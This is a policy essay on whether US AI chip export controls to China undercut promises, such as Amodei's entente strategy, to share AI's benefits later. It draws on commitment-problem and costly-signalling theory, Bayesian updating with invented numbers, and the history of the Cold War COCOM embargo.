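# AI chip export controls as evidence of whether the United States would share AI's benefits

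## The promise to share AI's benefits and the policies that restrict access

Export controls on AI chips forbid sellers to send the most powerful AI processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries without a government license. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022, mainly to limit China's ability to train or run the most powerful AI systems at scale.

Several proposals for managing advanced AI build on these controls. Under a lead-then-share strategy, the United States and its allies would gain a decisive lead, partly by denying chips to rivals, and would then share the benefits of AI (medicines, services, income) with other countries, including those rivals. China, the main target of the controls, has to judge that promise before anyone can test it, partly by looking at how the United States handles access to AI now. A government that is being denied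 chips has reason to doubt that the country denying them will later share the benefits.

### The promise in two versions

The best-known version of this promise comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies secures the chip supply chain, builds AI quickly, and blocks or delays adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority and would offer AI's benefits to a widening circle of countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The most hostile states would become isolated and would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain as everyone else, which is to stop competing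 with the democracies and receive all the benefits.

Amodei presented this as his current guess. He said he hoped it would lead to a lasting democratic advantage, an "eternal 1991". He also expected democracies to use their better AI to win the information war by providing services that autocracies could not block or monitor. Anders Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed the plan and described how it might apply to Beijing. China would get AI-enhanced civilian goods if it ended its aggression toward Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. On that reading, the promise could be made sincerely to the Chinese people and still threaten the government that has to accept it.

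*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), published three months before Amodei's essay, proposed something more like a treaty. Member states would make three commitments: to regulate frontier AI at home, to share the benefits of safe systems broadly, and to keep nonmembers from undercutting the arrangement. Export controls on AI hardware and cloud computing would be among the tools for the third. The countries that stand to gain most from AI would have to contribute to the benefits shared. Recipients could choose among subsidized access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut off its access to frontier hardware and software.

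Unlike Amodei's scheme, O'Keefe's would oblige members to share AI's benefits while the controls are in force. O'Keefe is also less definite about who may join. He left open whether membership should be limited to democracies, and noted that China had shown some initial openness to preventing an AI catastrophe. He conceded that nobody yet knows what a fair and attractive sharing regime would look like, and that some in the Global South think the nuclear precedents fell short of their aims.

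### What has become of the offer

Amodei made the promise to China most explicitly in a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that AI's benefits could reach the whole world, including China and other authoritarian countries, without also spreading its military capabilities. The provider would keep the model on its own computers and rent out access for uses such as developing cancer drugs or making energy production more efficient, while blocking questions about hydrogen bombs or the location of nuclear submarines. In the long run, he said, everyone should have access to all uses of AI under some form of international governance, and a United States in the lead would be in a position to make "some more magnanimous decisions".

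Amodei's later writing puts more weight on denying access. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) lists five defenses against AI-enabled autocracy. The first is to sell the Chinese Communist Party no chips, chipmaking tools or data centers, and none of the five is an offer of benefits. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, published *2028*, a policy paper that calls a lead over China a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states" but does not say what China would receive under them.

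Amodei (2026) renewed the offer in a changed form in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. The proposed coalition would share chips freely among its members, deny them to adversaries, and spread AI's economic benefits within the coalition, with some help for developing countries. It could admit countries less naturally aligned with the democracies, and ideally the whole world would join. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The stated condition for receiving the benefits in 2024 was to stop competing, but by 2026 the conditions included limits on how a state governs its own population, which the present Chinese government would probably find harder to accept.

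In the autumn, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan for pacing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In its last step, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes that step as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". Cooperation on safety might build trust, but it is not the same as sharing AI's benefits.

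Neither the United States nor any of its allies has officially pledged to share AI's benefits with China once a lead is secure. The US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents, an official step that Amodei welcomed in November, concerns safety rather than sharing benefits. The promise comes only from a researcher's proposal and a series of essays by Amodei, a company executive, and neither man can bind Washington. Amodei also has a commercial stake, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. Chinese state media have used this to criticize him. In People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an expert called his rhetoric about a Chinese lead "hostile" and "groundless".

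The main objection to the strategy is about safety more than sincerity. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark argues that the strategy is against American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because nobody yet knows how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) and a race to build it first may have no winner. A narrower problem is that the 2024 bargain would leave China more or less permanently in second place. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI on those terms.

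### Chips, licenses and TPP

Both versions of the promise depend on control of chips. Developers need chips to train an AI model, which takes a vast number of arithmetic operations over data, and to run the finished model every time someone uses it. According to Anthropic, more computing power has accounted for most of the gains in what models can do for more than a decade. Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that help them find better methods, so an advantage in chips tends to lead to an advantage in algorithms.

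The number of chips matters as much as their quality. In the Schneider interview, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had about 50,000 chips of mixed types, some of them probably smuggled. He thought it unrealistic to expect export controls to stop acquisitions of that size, but more realistic to expect them to stop a purchase of a million chips, which would be worth tens of billions of dollars and hard to hide.

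Few firms can make these chips. American companies, especially Nvidia, design most of them, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC of Taiwan manufactured about 90 percent of advanced AI chips when O'Keefe wrote in 2024, and its only major competitors were Samsung and Intel. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute more than 90 percent of the supply chain's value, which is why they can deny other countries access to the chips.

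The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules, keeps the list of controlled goods, decides on license applications together with other departments, and enforces the rules. An export license permits a particular transaction, and BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS often announces in advance how it will treat a class of applications. Under a "presumption of denial" nearly every application fails, while "case-by-case review" leaves room for approval. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan because the manufacturers rely on American technology. BIS can change most of the rules without a vote in Congress, so it can withdraw a permission as quickly as it can lift a ban.

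To decide which chips need a license, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip since 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the formula multiplies by bit length so that the TPP stays the same. TPP leaves out how fast a chip can access its memory and how well it communicates with other chips, which both affect its usefulness for AI.

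The combined TPP of all the chips a company makes also gives a rough measure of national capacity. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4 percent of Nvidia's total TPP in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If those figures are about right, China cannot soon replace what the controls withhold, and the value of any later sharing depends heavily on the leading country's good will.

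### The commitment problem

Good will is a weak foundation for a promise to share AI's benefits because of what political scientists call a commitment problem. This arises when nobody believes a promise, since the promiser will later have both the power and a reason to break it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses the idea to explain why states sometimes fight although both would prefer a settlement. A state that expects to grow stronger cannot guarantee that it won't use its new strength, so its neighbor may prefer to fight now. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Advanced AI could cause such a shift.

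A two-period example with invented payoffs illustrates the logic. In the first period, the leader is ahead but the rival can still race, so the leader offers to share AI's benefits now and later if the rival holds back. The leader earns 6 by sharing in this period, from trade and a calm rival, compared with 4 in a race. By the second period, a rival that held back can no longer retaliate, so the leader would earn 9 by withholding the benefits and still only 6 by sharing them.

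| Course of events | Leader's payoff | Rival's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back, leader keeps sharing | 6 + 6 = 12 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Rival holds back, leader then withholds | 6 + 9 = 15 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Rival races | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

Both sides do better under a bargain that the leader keeps than in a race. But the rival can see that, when the time comes, the leader will prefer a payoff of 9 from breaking the bargain to 6 from keeping it. The rival therefore expects a payoff of 4 if it holds back, so it races for a payoff of 5.

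The rival may be unsure whether it faces a sharer, which would keep its word after winning, or a withholder, which would not. If it gives the sharer a probability *p*, holding back is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*, which beats racing once *p* exceeds one quarter. A lead-then-share strategy requires much more trust, because the leader denies access before it shares. If chip controls cut the rival's first-period payoff for holding back from 3 to 1, holding back is worth only 2 + 4*p*, and *p* has to exceed three quarters.

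The result holds only if the leader gains more by withholding access than by sharing it, which is disputable. Renting out a model is a business, as Amodei pointed out, and a dominant provider that shut out a sixth of humanity would lose income. But selling chips to China was also a business, and Washington restricted it on security grounds.

The length of the US lead also affects whether a rival could punish a broken promise. In the Schneider interview, Amodei thought the United States could hope for a lead of two years at most, and a rival that expects to catch up by then keeps some of that power. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also warned that AI that designs its own successors could give the leader a runaway advantage. If Beijing takes that possibility seriously, it has to assume it may never regain any leverage.

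A leader could make its promise more believable by handing over something it cannot take back, but it also has to worry about whether recipients will keep their commitments. O'Keefe warned that a recipient might leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received, so he wanted forms of sharing that would survive a defection. Dependency-based access, which the provider can withdraw, is the obvious solution, but it protects only the provider. Recipients face a practical risk of losing access. In June 2026, a day after Amodei published his coalition plan, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026).

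### The policies, by date

A rival trying to estimate *p* can use the following record, which mostly covers American policy but also includes how others have responded.

- **1949–1994:** The United States and its allies run a joint embargo on strategic technology for communist countries.
- **2014 onward:** China pays for a chip industry of its own, and speeds up the effort after the American controls.
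- **October 2022 to December 2024:** BIS restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in three main rounds.
- **January to May 2025:** The AI diffusion rule extends chip licensing to most of the world, until a new administration abandons it.
- **January 2025 onward:** DeepSeek's R1 draws worldwide attention to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run and keep.
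- **April 2025 onward:** Washington blocks sales of certain chips to China, then allows them in return for a share of the revenue.
- **May 2025 onward:** Members of Congress propose location verification, meaning checks that an exported chip is where its license says it should be.
- **July 2025:** An executive order creates the American AI exports program, which offers complete AI systems to partner countries.
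- **November 2026:** A new BIS rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centers abroad.

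## How a rival infers intentions from technology denial

A rival cannot observe the leader's intentions, so it has to estimate *p*, the probability that the leader would share after winning, from license decisions, shipments and new programs. For each action, it has to ask whether a leader who would share is more likely to take it than one who would not. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the early 1970s, and their results explain why some acts of denial should change a rival's estimate a great deal and others hardly at all.

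### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell able applicants from less able ones when everyone claims to be able. In his main example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's productivity, but it takes less productive workers twice as much effort. Measured in the same units as wages, the effort needed for *y* units of schooling is *y* for them and *y*/2 for the others. Suppose employers pay 2 to everyone with at least *y*\* units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Reaching *y*\* then raises a worker's wage by 1, which is not worth the effort for less productive workers if *y*\* is above 1, but is worth it for more productive workers if *y*\* is below 2. If employers set *y*\* anywhere between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get that much schooling,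 so a diploma reliably identifies them.

The diploma works as a signal because it is harder for one group to earn than for the other. If it were equally hard for both, it would not separate them, and the same is true of signals that back a promise to share AI's benefits. In the two-period example above, a withholder that persuades its rival to hold back earns 15, against 8 in a race, so it gains 7 from being believed. A sharer with the same payoffs that would never break its word earns 12 against 8, so it gains only 4. If the leader tried to prove its good faith by spending money, a withholder would be willing to spend more than a sharer. The sharer needs a costly signal, meaning an act that a withholder would lose too much by copying. It could, for example, weaken its own ability to withhold later by handing over equipment. A sharer would lose little by doing this, because it never planned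 to withhold, but a withholder would lose what it hoped to gain.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that a government can send. It can sink costs by spending money it cannot recover, as when it mobilizes troops, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it breaks its word. Fearon's main example of tied hands is the "audience cost", the punishment a leader's own public inflicts for backing down. In his model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

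A country that wanted to show it would share AI's benefits could sink costs by building data centers abroad at its own expense, or tie its hands with a treaty or statute that penalized withholding. Martin (2010) points out in *International Institutions* that sinking costs is a way of signaling, while tying hands is a way of making a commitment. In the two-period example, a penalty of more than 3 would reduce the leader's payoff for withholding from 9 to less than the 6 it gets for sharing. Even a withholder would then share, so the rival would no longer need to know which type it faced. An agency rule that BIS can rewrite on its own imposes no such penalty.

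In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), Quek added two more kinds of costly signal. Installment costs come due over time no matter what the sender does, like the upkeep of troops stationed abroad. Reducible costs come up front, but the sender recovers some of them by following through. A data center built for a foreign customer would be an example, since it pays for itself only if the customer is allowed to use it. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a sender more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

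Robert Jervis had made a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal, in his sense, is a statement or act whose meaning rests on convention, such as a diplomatic note or a promise, and a deceiver can send one as easily as an honest government can. An index is evidence that observers believe to be tied to a state's real capabilities or intentions, which makes it hard to fake. The terms are confusing because Fearon's costly signal is closer to what Jervis called an index than to what he called a signal.

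Amodei's essays are signals by Jervis's definition, and so would be an official pledge that no action backed up. China might find an index in conduct that the United States has little reason to stage for it, such as how the United States treats poor countries that could never threaten it. But an index is useful only while the observed government is not manipulating it. If Washington knew that Beijing was watching its AI aid to poor countries, even a government that intended to withhold AI's benefits might give that aid generously.

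### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule shows how far an act should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the act = odds before the act × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that a sharer would take a given action, divided by the probability that a withholder would. If both are equally likely to take it, the ratio is one and the rival learns nothing from it.

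Suppose the rival starts with a 0.30 probability that the leader is a sharer. The table shows three acts, each judged separately from that starting point. All the numbers are invented.

| Act | Probability from a sharer | Probability from a withholder | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad denial of AI chips | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Denial of medical AI | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
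| Costly act of sharing | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.00 | 0.63 |

For chip denial, the odds start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 0.84 gives odds of 0.36, which is a probability of 0.36/1.36, or about 0.27. The belief barely changes because the rival expected the denial from either type.

Each result depends on a different assumption. Chip denial only slightly lowers the rival's belief that the United States would share, because a sharer is assumed to deny chips 80 percent of the time out of caution. If that figure were 40 percent, the belief would fall to about 0.15. Denying medical AI lowers the belief much more because a sharer would seldom have a reason to do it. If medical models could also help people make biological weapons, a sharer might deny them 45 percent of the time, and the belief would fall only to 0.24. Sharing at a sacrifice raises the belief because a withholder would rarely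 do it. If a withholder did it 15 percent of the time, the belief would rise only to 0.36.

If the leader has not yet performed the costly act, that is also evidence against its being a sharer, but a rival should not read much into it. In the table, a sharer fails to perform the act 80 percent of the time and a withholder 95 percent of the time. These are the same figures as for chip denial, so inaction would also lower the rival's belief that the leader is a sharer from 0.30 to 0.27.

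Chip denial can still change what the rival does by raising the value of *p* needed for holding back, which rose from one quarter to three quarters in the earlier example. A belief of 0.27 would have been just enough before the denial but far too low after it. One costly act of sharing would then raise the belief to about 0.59, which is still too low. A second, if it were independent evidence, would raise it to about 0.85, which is enough.

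Independence matters for acts of denial as well. A rival that treated three rounds of chip controls as separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 0.84, would reduce its belief from 0.30 to 0.20. But if the later rounds mostly close loopholes in the first, both types would probably have issued them after choosing the policy, so those rounds add little evidence and a new kind of denial would be more informative.

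### Fear and greed

A rival can infer little about American intentions from chip denial, because states with different motives are about equally likely to do it. Charles Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), distinguishes security-seeking states, which want to protect what they have, from greedy states, which want to expand for reasons other than security. A security-seeking United States might deny China chips because it feared what the Chinese military would do with them. A greedy United States might deny them to secure its own dominance, and China would see much the same license refusals in either case.

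This uncertainty can produce a security dilemma, in which states that mean each other no harm end up competing because neither can be sure of the other. One state's precautions make the other less secure, and the other responds with precautions of its own. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the payoffs in a model developed by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which each state chooses to cooperate or defect:

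| Outcome for a state | Payoff if it seeks security | Payoff if it is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

A greedy state does better by defecting whatever the other side does. A security seeker's best choice depends on its trust, *t*, the probability that the other side also seeks security. If security seekers cooperate and greedy states defect, cooperating is worth 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, while defecting is worth *t*. A security seeker therefore cooperates only if *t* is more than one half.

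Suppose denying chips counts as defecting and Washington puts the chance that China is a security seeker at 40 percent. Washington will deny the chips whatever its own motives are, so Beijing cannot infer those motives from the denial. Beijing could learn about them this way only if it believed Washington trusted it. If Chinese officials think their own peaceful intentions are obvious, they will see less reason for Americans to fear China than American officials do, and will treat the controls as stronger evidence of greed than they are.

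The technologies a leader denies can help a rival judge whether it is acting from fear or from a desire for dominance. Fear is a more plausible motive for banning chips for a military supercomputer than for banning a cancer-screening service. But when the same chip serves both purposes, fear could explain many different restrictions, and a government that wants dominance will usually describe its motive as security.

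A security-seeking leader is not necessarily a sharer. Whether a state is "security-seeking" or "greedy" depends on its motives, not on whether it would be a "sharer" or a "withholder" after winning. A leader that denied chips out of fear might go on withholding AI's benefits for as long as it stayed afraid, and a resentful rival trying to catch up would give it reasons to stay afraid. Good evidence that the United States is acting from fear would therefore raise the probability that it would share later, but would not make sharing certain.

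### Reassurance by small costly steps

Two security seekers can sometimes escape this dilemma. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that they can reassure each other if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. He developed the idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where two states play the game above twice. The first round is worth α times as much as the second, and each state sees what the other did in the first round before choosing again.

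If α is too small, a greedy state will cooperate in the first round to win trust and then exploit it in the second. If α is too large, a distrustful security seeker will not risk the first step. In between, only security seekers cooperate in the first round, so each can recognize the other. With the payoffs in the table and *t* below one half, the range that works is:

2*t* < α < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

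The lower limit on α keeps greedy states from posing as security seekers. A greedy state that does so gives up α in the first round for a probability *t* of winning 2 in the second, which is not worthwhile once α exceeds 2*t*. A security seeker gives up only α(1 − 2*t*) for the same chance of gaining 2 from lasting cooperation. Above the upper limit, even this loss is larger than the expected gain.

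The first step has to be worth between 0.6 and 1.5 times the stakes of the second round if *t* is 0.30, and between 0.20 and 0.25 times those stakes if *t* is 0.10. Distrustful states therefore need to begin with smaller steps. The range narrows as trust falls but never disappears, and Kydd concluded that security seekers can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at first.

Offensive realists, who hold that states have to assume the worst about one another, doubt that such a middle range exists in practice. They argue that any gesture safe enough for a fearful state to make will also be easy enough for a hostile state to fake. Yoder and Haynes found in a laboratory experiment, with incentives like those in Kydd's game, that reassurance can work but is less reliable than the theory suggests. Cooperation between peaceful players was most successful at intermediate stakes, as Kydd's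 model predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Even the most credible gestures left the players quite uncertain, and peaceful pairs often ended up competing. Low initial trust also made cooperation significantly harder, which should not have happened if the players had simply chosen the right first step.

A lead-then-share strategy makes it even harder for the leader to reassure its rival. If the final prize is a lasting advantage in AI, almost anything the leader shares beforehand is small in comparison, so even a leader that planned to withhold the benefits later would share it to keep the rival from racing. Something large enough to be convincing, such as a million advanced chips, might also be large enough to help the rival overtake the leader. The model also assumes that a state can protect itself in the second round if the other side turns out to be greedy, but a rival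 that has fallen far behind in AI may no longer be able to.

### How real observers judge

Governments often don't reach the conclusions that a careful observer would reach using Bayes' rule. Yarhi-Milo's article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), which preceded her book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), examines whether leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary's long-term intentions by its military capabilities, by its costly actions, or by whatever information was vivid and fit their own expectations. It covers three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration as relations with the Soviet Union collapsed, and Reagan's second term as the Cold War ended. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

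Costly actions did matter to leaders, but they rarely agreed on what those actions meant. When the Soviet Union intervened in the Horn of Africa in 1978, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw part of a larger design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw an attempt to exploit a local opportunity. Carter came to regard Soviet aims as expansionist only after the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, partly because he felt the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had betrayed the understanding they had reached in person that June. Vance thought the invasion was an aberration with mainly defensive motives, and he never changed his view.

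Reassuring actions divided officials too. By 1988, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted unequal cuts in missiles, begun to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections. Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, decided that Soviet intentions had changed. Caspar Weinberger, who had been Reagan's defense secretary, saw none of this as evidence that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive aims. Reagan was also swayed by things that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. He trusted the impressions he had formed at four summits, and he was pleased when people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits. British leaders had likewise given weight to Hitler's private assurances.

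American intelligence agencies, by contrast, judged Soviet intentions mainly by the size and quality of the Soviet arsenal, and British military chiefs judged Germany's by the pace of its rearmament. Yarhi-Milo's explanation is that agencies use the evidence they have the most expertise in collecting. If China's agencies work similarly, their analysts may pay most attention to how much computing power the United States has and how much it denies to China, while Chinese leaders may be more affected by a summit or a broken assurance. That is a guess, since all three cases concern democracies judging nondemocratic adversaries, which Yarhi-Milo chose partly because authoritarian governments have not released enough records for comparable research. She also did not try to establish whether the officials were right.

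Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, found a similar pattern among the American public in two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The experiments tested whether costly signals of reassurance changed people's beliefs. The people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their minds. The signals therefore pushed opinions further apart, although the usual theory predicts that they would converge.

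In terms of Bayes' rule, such people may be using different likelihood ratios. Suppose two Chinese officials both start at 0.30 and then see the costly act of sharing in the table. One thinks a withholder would have done it only 5 percent of the time, so his belief rises to 0.63. The other suspects a scheme to make China dependent and thinks a withholder would have done it 18 percent of the time, so his belief rises only to 0.32. Both have applied the rule correctly. But Yarhi-Milo also found officials who would not update at all, which no ratio can justify if they accept that the act is informative.

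Other experiments suggest that people believe hostile acts more readily than friendly ones. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of the US public. Respondents took the mobilization of a small part of another country's army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not regard even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. *Diplomacy by Committee* compares how groups and individuals judge an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. The groups began with higher estimates and changed them less when given new information. Committees make many of the decisions in Beijing and Washington, so first impressions may be hard to change in either capital.

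These experiments tested Americans, mostly on military threats, so they are weak evidence about how Chinese officials judge chip policy. Still, they all suggest that the worked example is too optimistic. A real rival would probably lose more trust after a denial than the 0.03 in the table, and gain less after sharing than the table shows.

### Four questions for each case

The theory and the evidence on real observers suggest four questions to ask about each policy.

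1. What did the act cost the leader? A government that gives up revenue, upsets its own companies or weakens its own position is doing something that a government with other aims might not. The cost has to differ between a sharer and a withholder, however. American chipmakers lose sales under export controls whether Washington is acting from fear or greed, so the loss shows that the government is serious but not what it wants.

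2. What did the leader deny, and to whom? A ban on the most powerful chips for a military rival is easy to explain by fear. Denying medical services to the same country, or chips to a small country that poses no threat, is much harder to explain that way.

3. Would a sharer have done the same? This is the likelihood ratio in words, and it is the hardest question to answer because nobody can observe the sharer. The best available evidence is whether the leader had a narrower option that would have met its security concern, and whether it took that option.

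4. Can the leader undo it? Access that the leader can cut off next month is a weak reassurance, because a withholder could offer it too and take it back after winning. Chips that have already been delivered are a stronger one. Denial also varies in this way: a ban that BIS could lift after an agreement is weaker evidence of permanent exclusion than one designed to keep the rival years behind.

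## The Cold War technology embargo and how its targets read it

From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to coordinate their embargo on technology exports to communist countries. Historians can now read some of what Soviet and Chinese leaders said privately about that embargo, but nobody outside Beijing can yet read what Chinese leaders have said privately about the chip controls.

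### How COCOM worked

COCOM began work in Paris in January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Eight more countries, including West Germany and Japan, had joined by 1953, and Spain and Australia later brought the total to 17. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, described COCOM as an informal body based on no treaty and probably no written agreement. No member had a legal duty to obey it, so every decision had to be unanimous. At first, American aid gave the Europeans a strong reason to cooperate. Western Europe received almost $6.3 billion in American aid in 1949, while its total trade with Eastern Europe was about $1.8 billion.

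COCOM kept three lists, for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Most disputes concerned the industrial list, which covered goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. This list had three categories. Members agreed not to sell goods in the first without COCOM's permission. They could sell goods in the second up to a fixed quantity, and goods in the third if they reported the sale and watched how the buyer used them. The lists were secret, but the American government published its own list and marked the items it controlled alone. Anyone could work out roughly what COCOM controlled by removing the marked items from the American list.

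A company that wanted to sell something in the first category could have its government request an exception. Delegates met every week to consider these requests, and a single objection could block one. In 1977 they considered 1,087 requests and refused 31. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. It made more than 400 requests of its own, and its partners refused none of them. American officials also often missed the 18-day deadline for a decision, and some people in allied countries suspected them of holding up foreign sales to help American firms. The governments COCOM was aimed at had even more reason than its members to doubt that security was the whole motive.

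### What Moscow and Beijing could observe

During the Korean War, in which Chinese troops fought American ones, COCOM's members set up a separate China Committee (CHINCOM) and applied stricter controls to China and North Korea than to the Soviet Union. This gap became known as the China differential. It widened in August 1954, a year after the fighting stopped, when the allies cut the embargo list for the Soviet bloc to 170 items, down from 265 in March, but kept the controls on China in place. China was much poorer than the Soviet Union and had no nuclear weapons, so Beijing probably saw the gap more as a punishment than a precaution.

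The stricter controls on China were weakening well before they collapsed. According to Kalijarvi's *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (1957), members sought exceptions to sell China $3 million of embargoed goods in 1954 and more than $79 million in 1956. The CIA's *British Considerations of the Reduction of East-West Trade Controls* reports that British negotiators argued that China could get anything essential through Eastern Europe, and that they could no longer defend the policy's logic in Parliament. In 1957 Britain announced that it would relax its controls. Norway did the same, according to *Time*. CHINCOM soon stopped operating separately.

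The United States, however, kept its own ban on trade with China. *China-U.S. Trade* (Holliday and Hardt, 1981) traces the end of this "no-trade policy" to the improvement in relations that began under President Nixon. A Chinese official could therefore have concluded that America's allies cared less about denying China technology than about selling to it. He could also have seen that the American ban lasted nearly two decades after the war that had justified it, and that caution explained the original ban better than its continuation.

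The controls on the Soviet Union loosened during détente, the easing of superpower tensions in the 1970s. The value of the exceptions that COCOM approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, and computers accounted for most of it. The CIA attributed the general loosening to the fact that Soviet factories could make more of the listed goods, many members wanted the trade, and countries outside COCOM had begun to supply the same items. None of these reasons involved a decision that the Soviet Union deserved better access. Washington also used licenses to express displeasure. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to Tass, the Soviet news agency. He reversed himself the following April, but a French firm eventually got the contract.

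After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the allies largely stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, and the 1982–83 review of the lists included an attempt to reverse the earlier loosening. Although the allies were quarreling at the time over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, they tightened some of their licensing and enforcement, according to the National Academies.

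The best-known violation came in the same years. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg, and Soviet shipbuilders used them to make quieter submarine propellers. When the sales came to light in 1987, Japan prosecuted two Toshiba Machine executives and the United States imposed sanctions. The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair supports the view that Washington acted from fear, because an ordinary-looking industrial machine had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. For Moscow it was further evidence that somebody in the West would usually sell it restricted technology.

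### What their leaders concluded

In September 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, discussed trade with the American under secretary of state, Douglas Dillon. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Khrushchev said that if Washington kept its discriminatory rules, it must want the cold war to continue. Dillon replied that the Soviet Union could already buy more than 90 percent of what the American market offered, including machinery for making shoes and synthetic fabrics. Khrushchev took this as an insult. He said he had not come to America to learn how to make shoes or sausage, and that he wanted the right to trade on equal terms. Dillon pointed out that shoe machinery had been on one of the Soviet Union's shopping lists, but this did not appease Khrushchev.

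Dillon was offering the benefits of American industry without its strategic technology, much as a lead-then-share strategy would offer medicines and services without chips. Khrushchev's reaction suggests that a rival may resent such an offer even when it wants the goods. But he was bargaining for trade and credit, so he had a reason to sound offended.

Khrushchev spoke differently to Mao Zedong in August 1958. He had recently written to President Eisenhower to ask for help with the Soviet chemical industry, and according to the Soviet record, *Third Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with Mao Zedong* (1958), he told Mao that the request was "a propaganda gesture". The Soviet leadership fully expected Eisenhower to refuse, and planned to respond by telling both peoples that the Americans did not want Soviet living standards to rise. Eisenhower instead sent a good reply, which Khrushchev had not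 yet published because during that summer's crisis in Iraq "we needed to print bad letters, not good ones".

Khrushchev also told Mao that the United States helped no country to develop its economy, not even its allies, because it feared competition. He said this six years after the end of the Marshall Plan, under which the United States had paid for much of Western Europe's recovery. Sharing on that scale had not impressed him enough to mention. The conversation is better evidence than a speech, but it was hardly candid. Khrushchev wanted to impress an ally, and the two men exchanged economic forecasts that turned out to be absurd.

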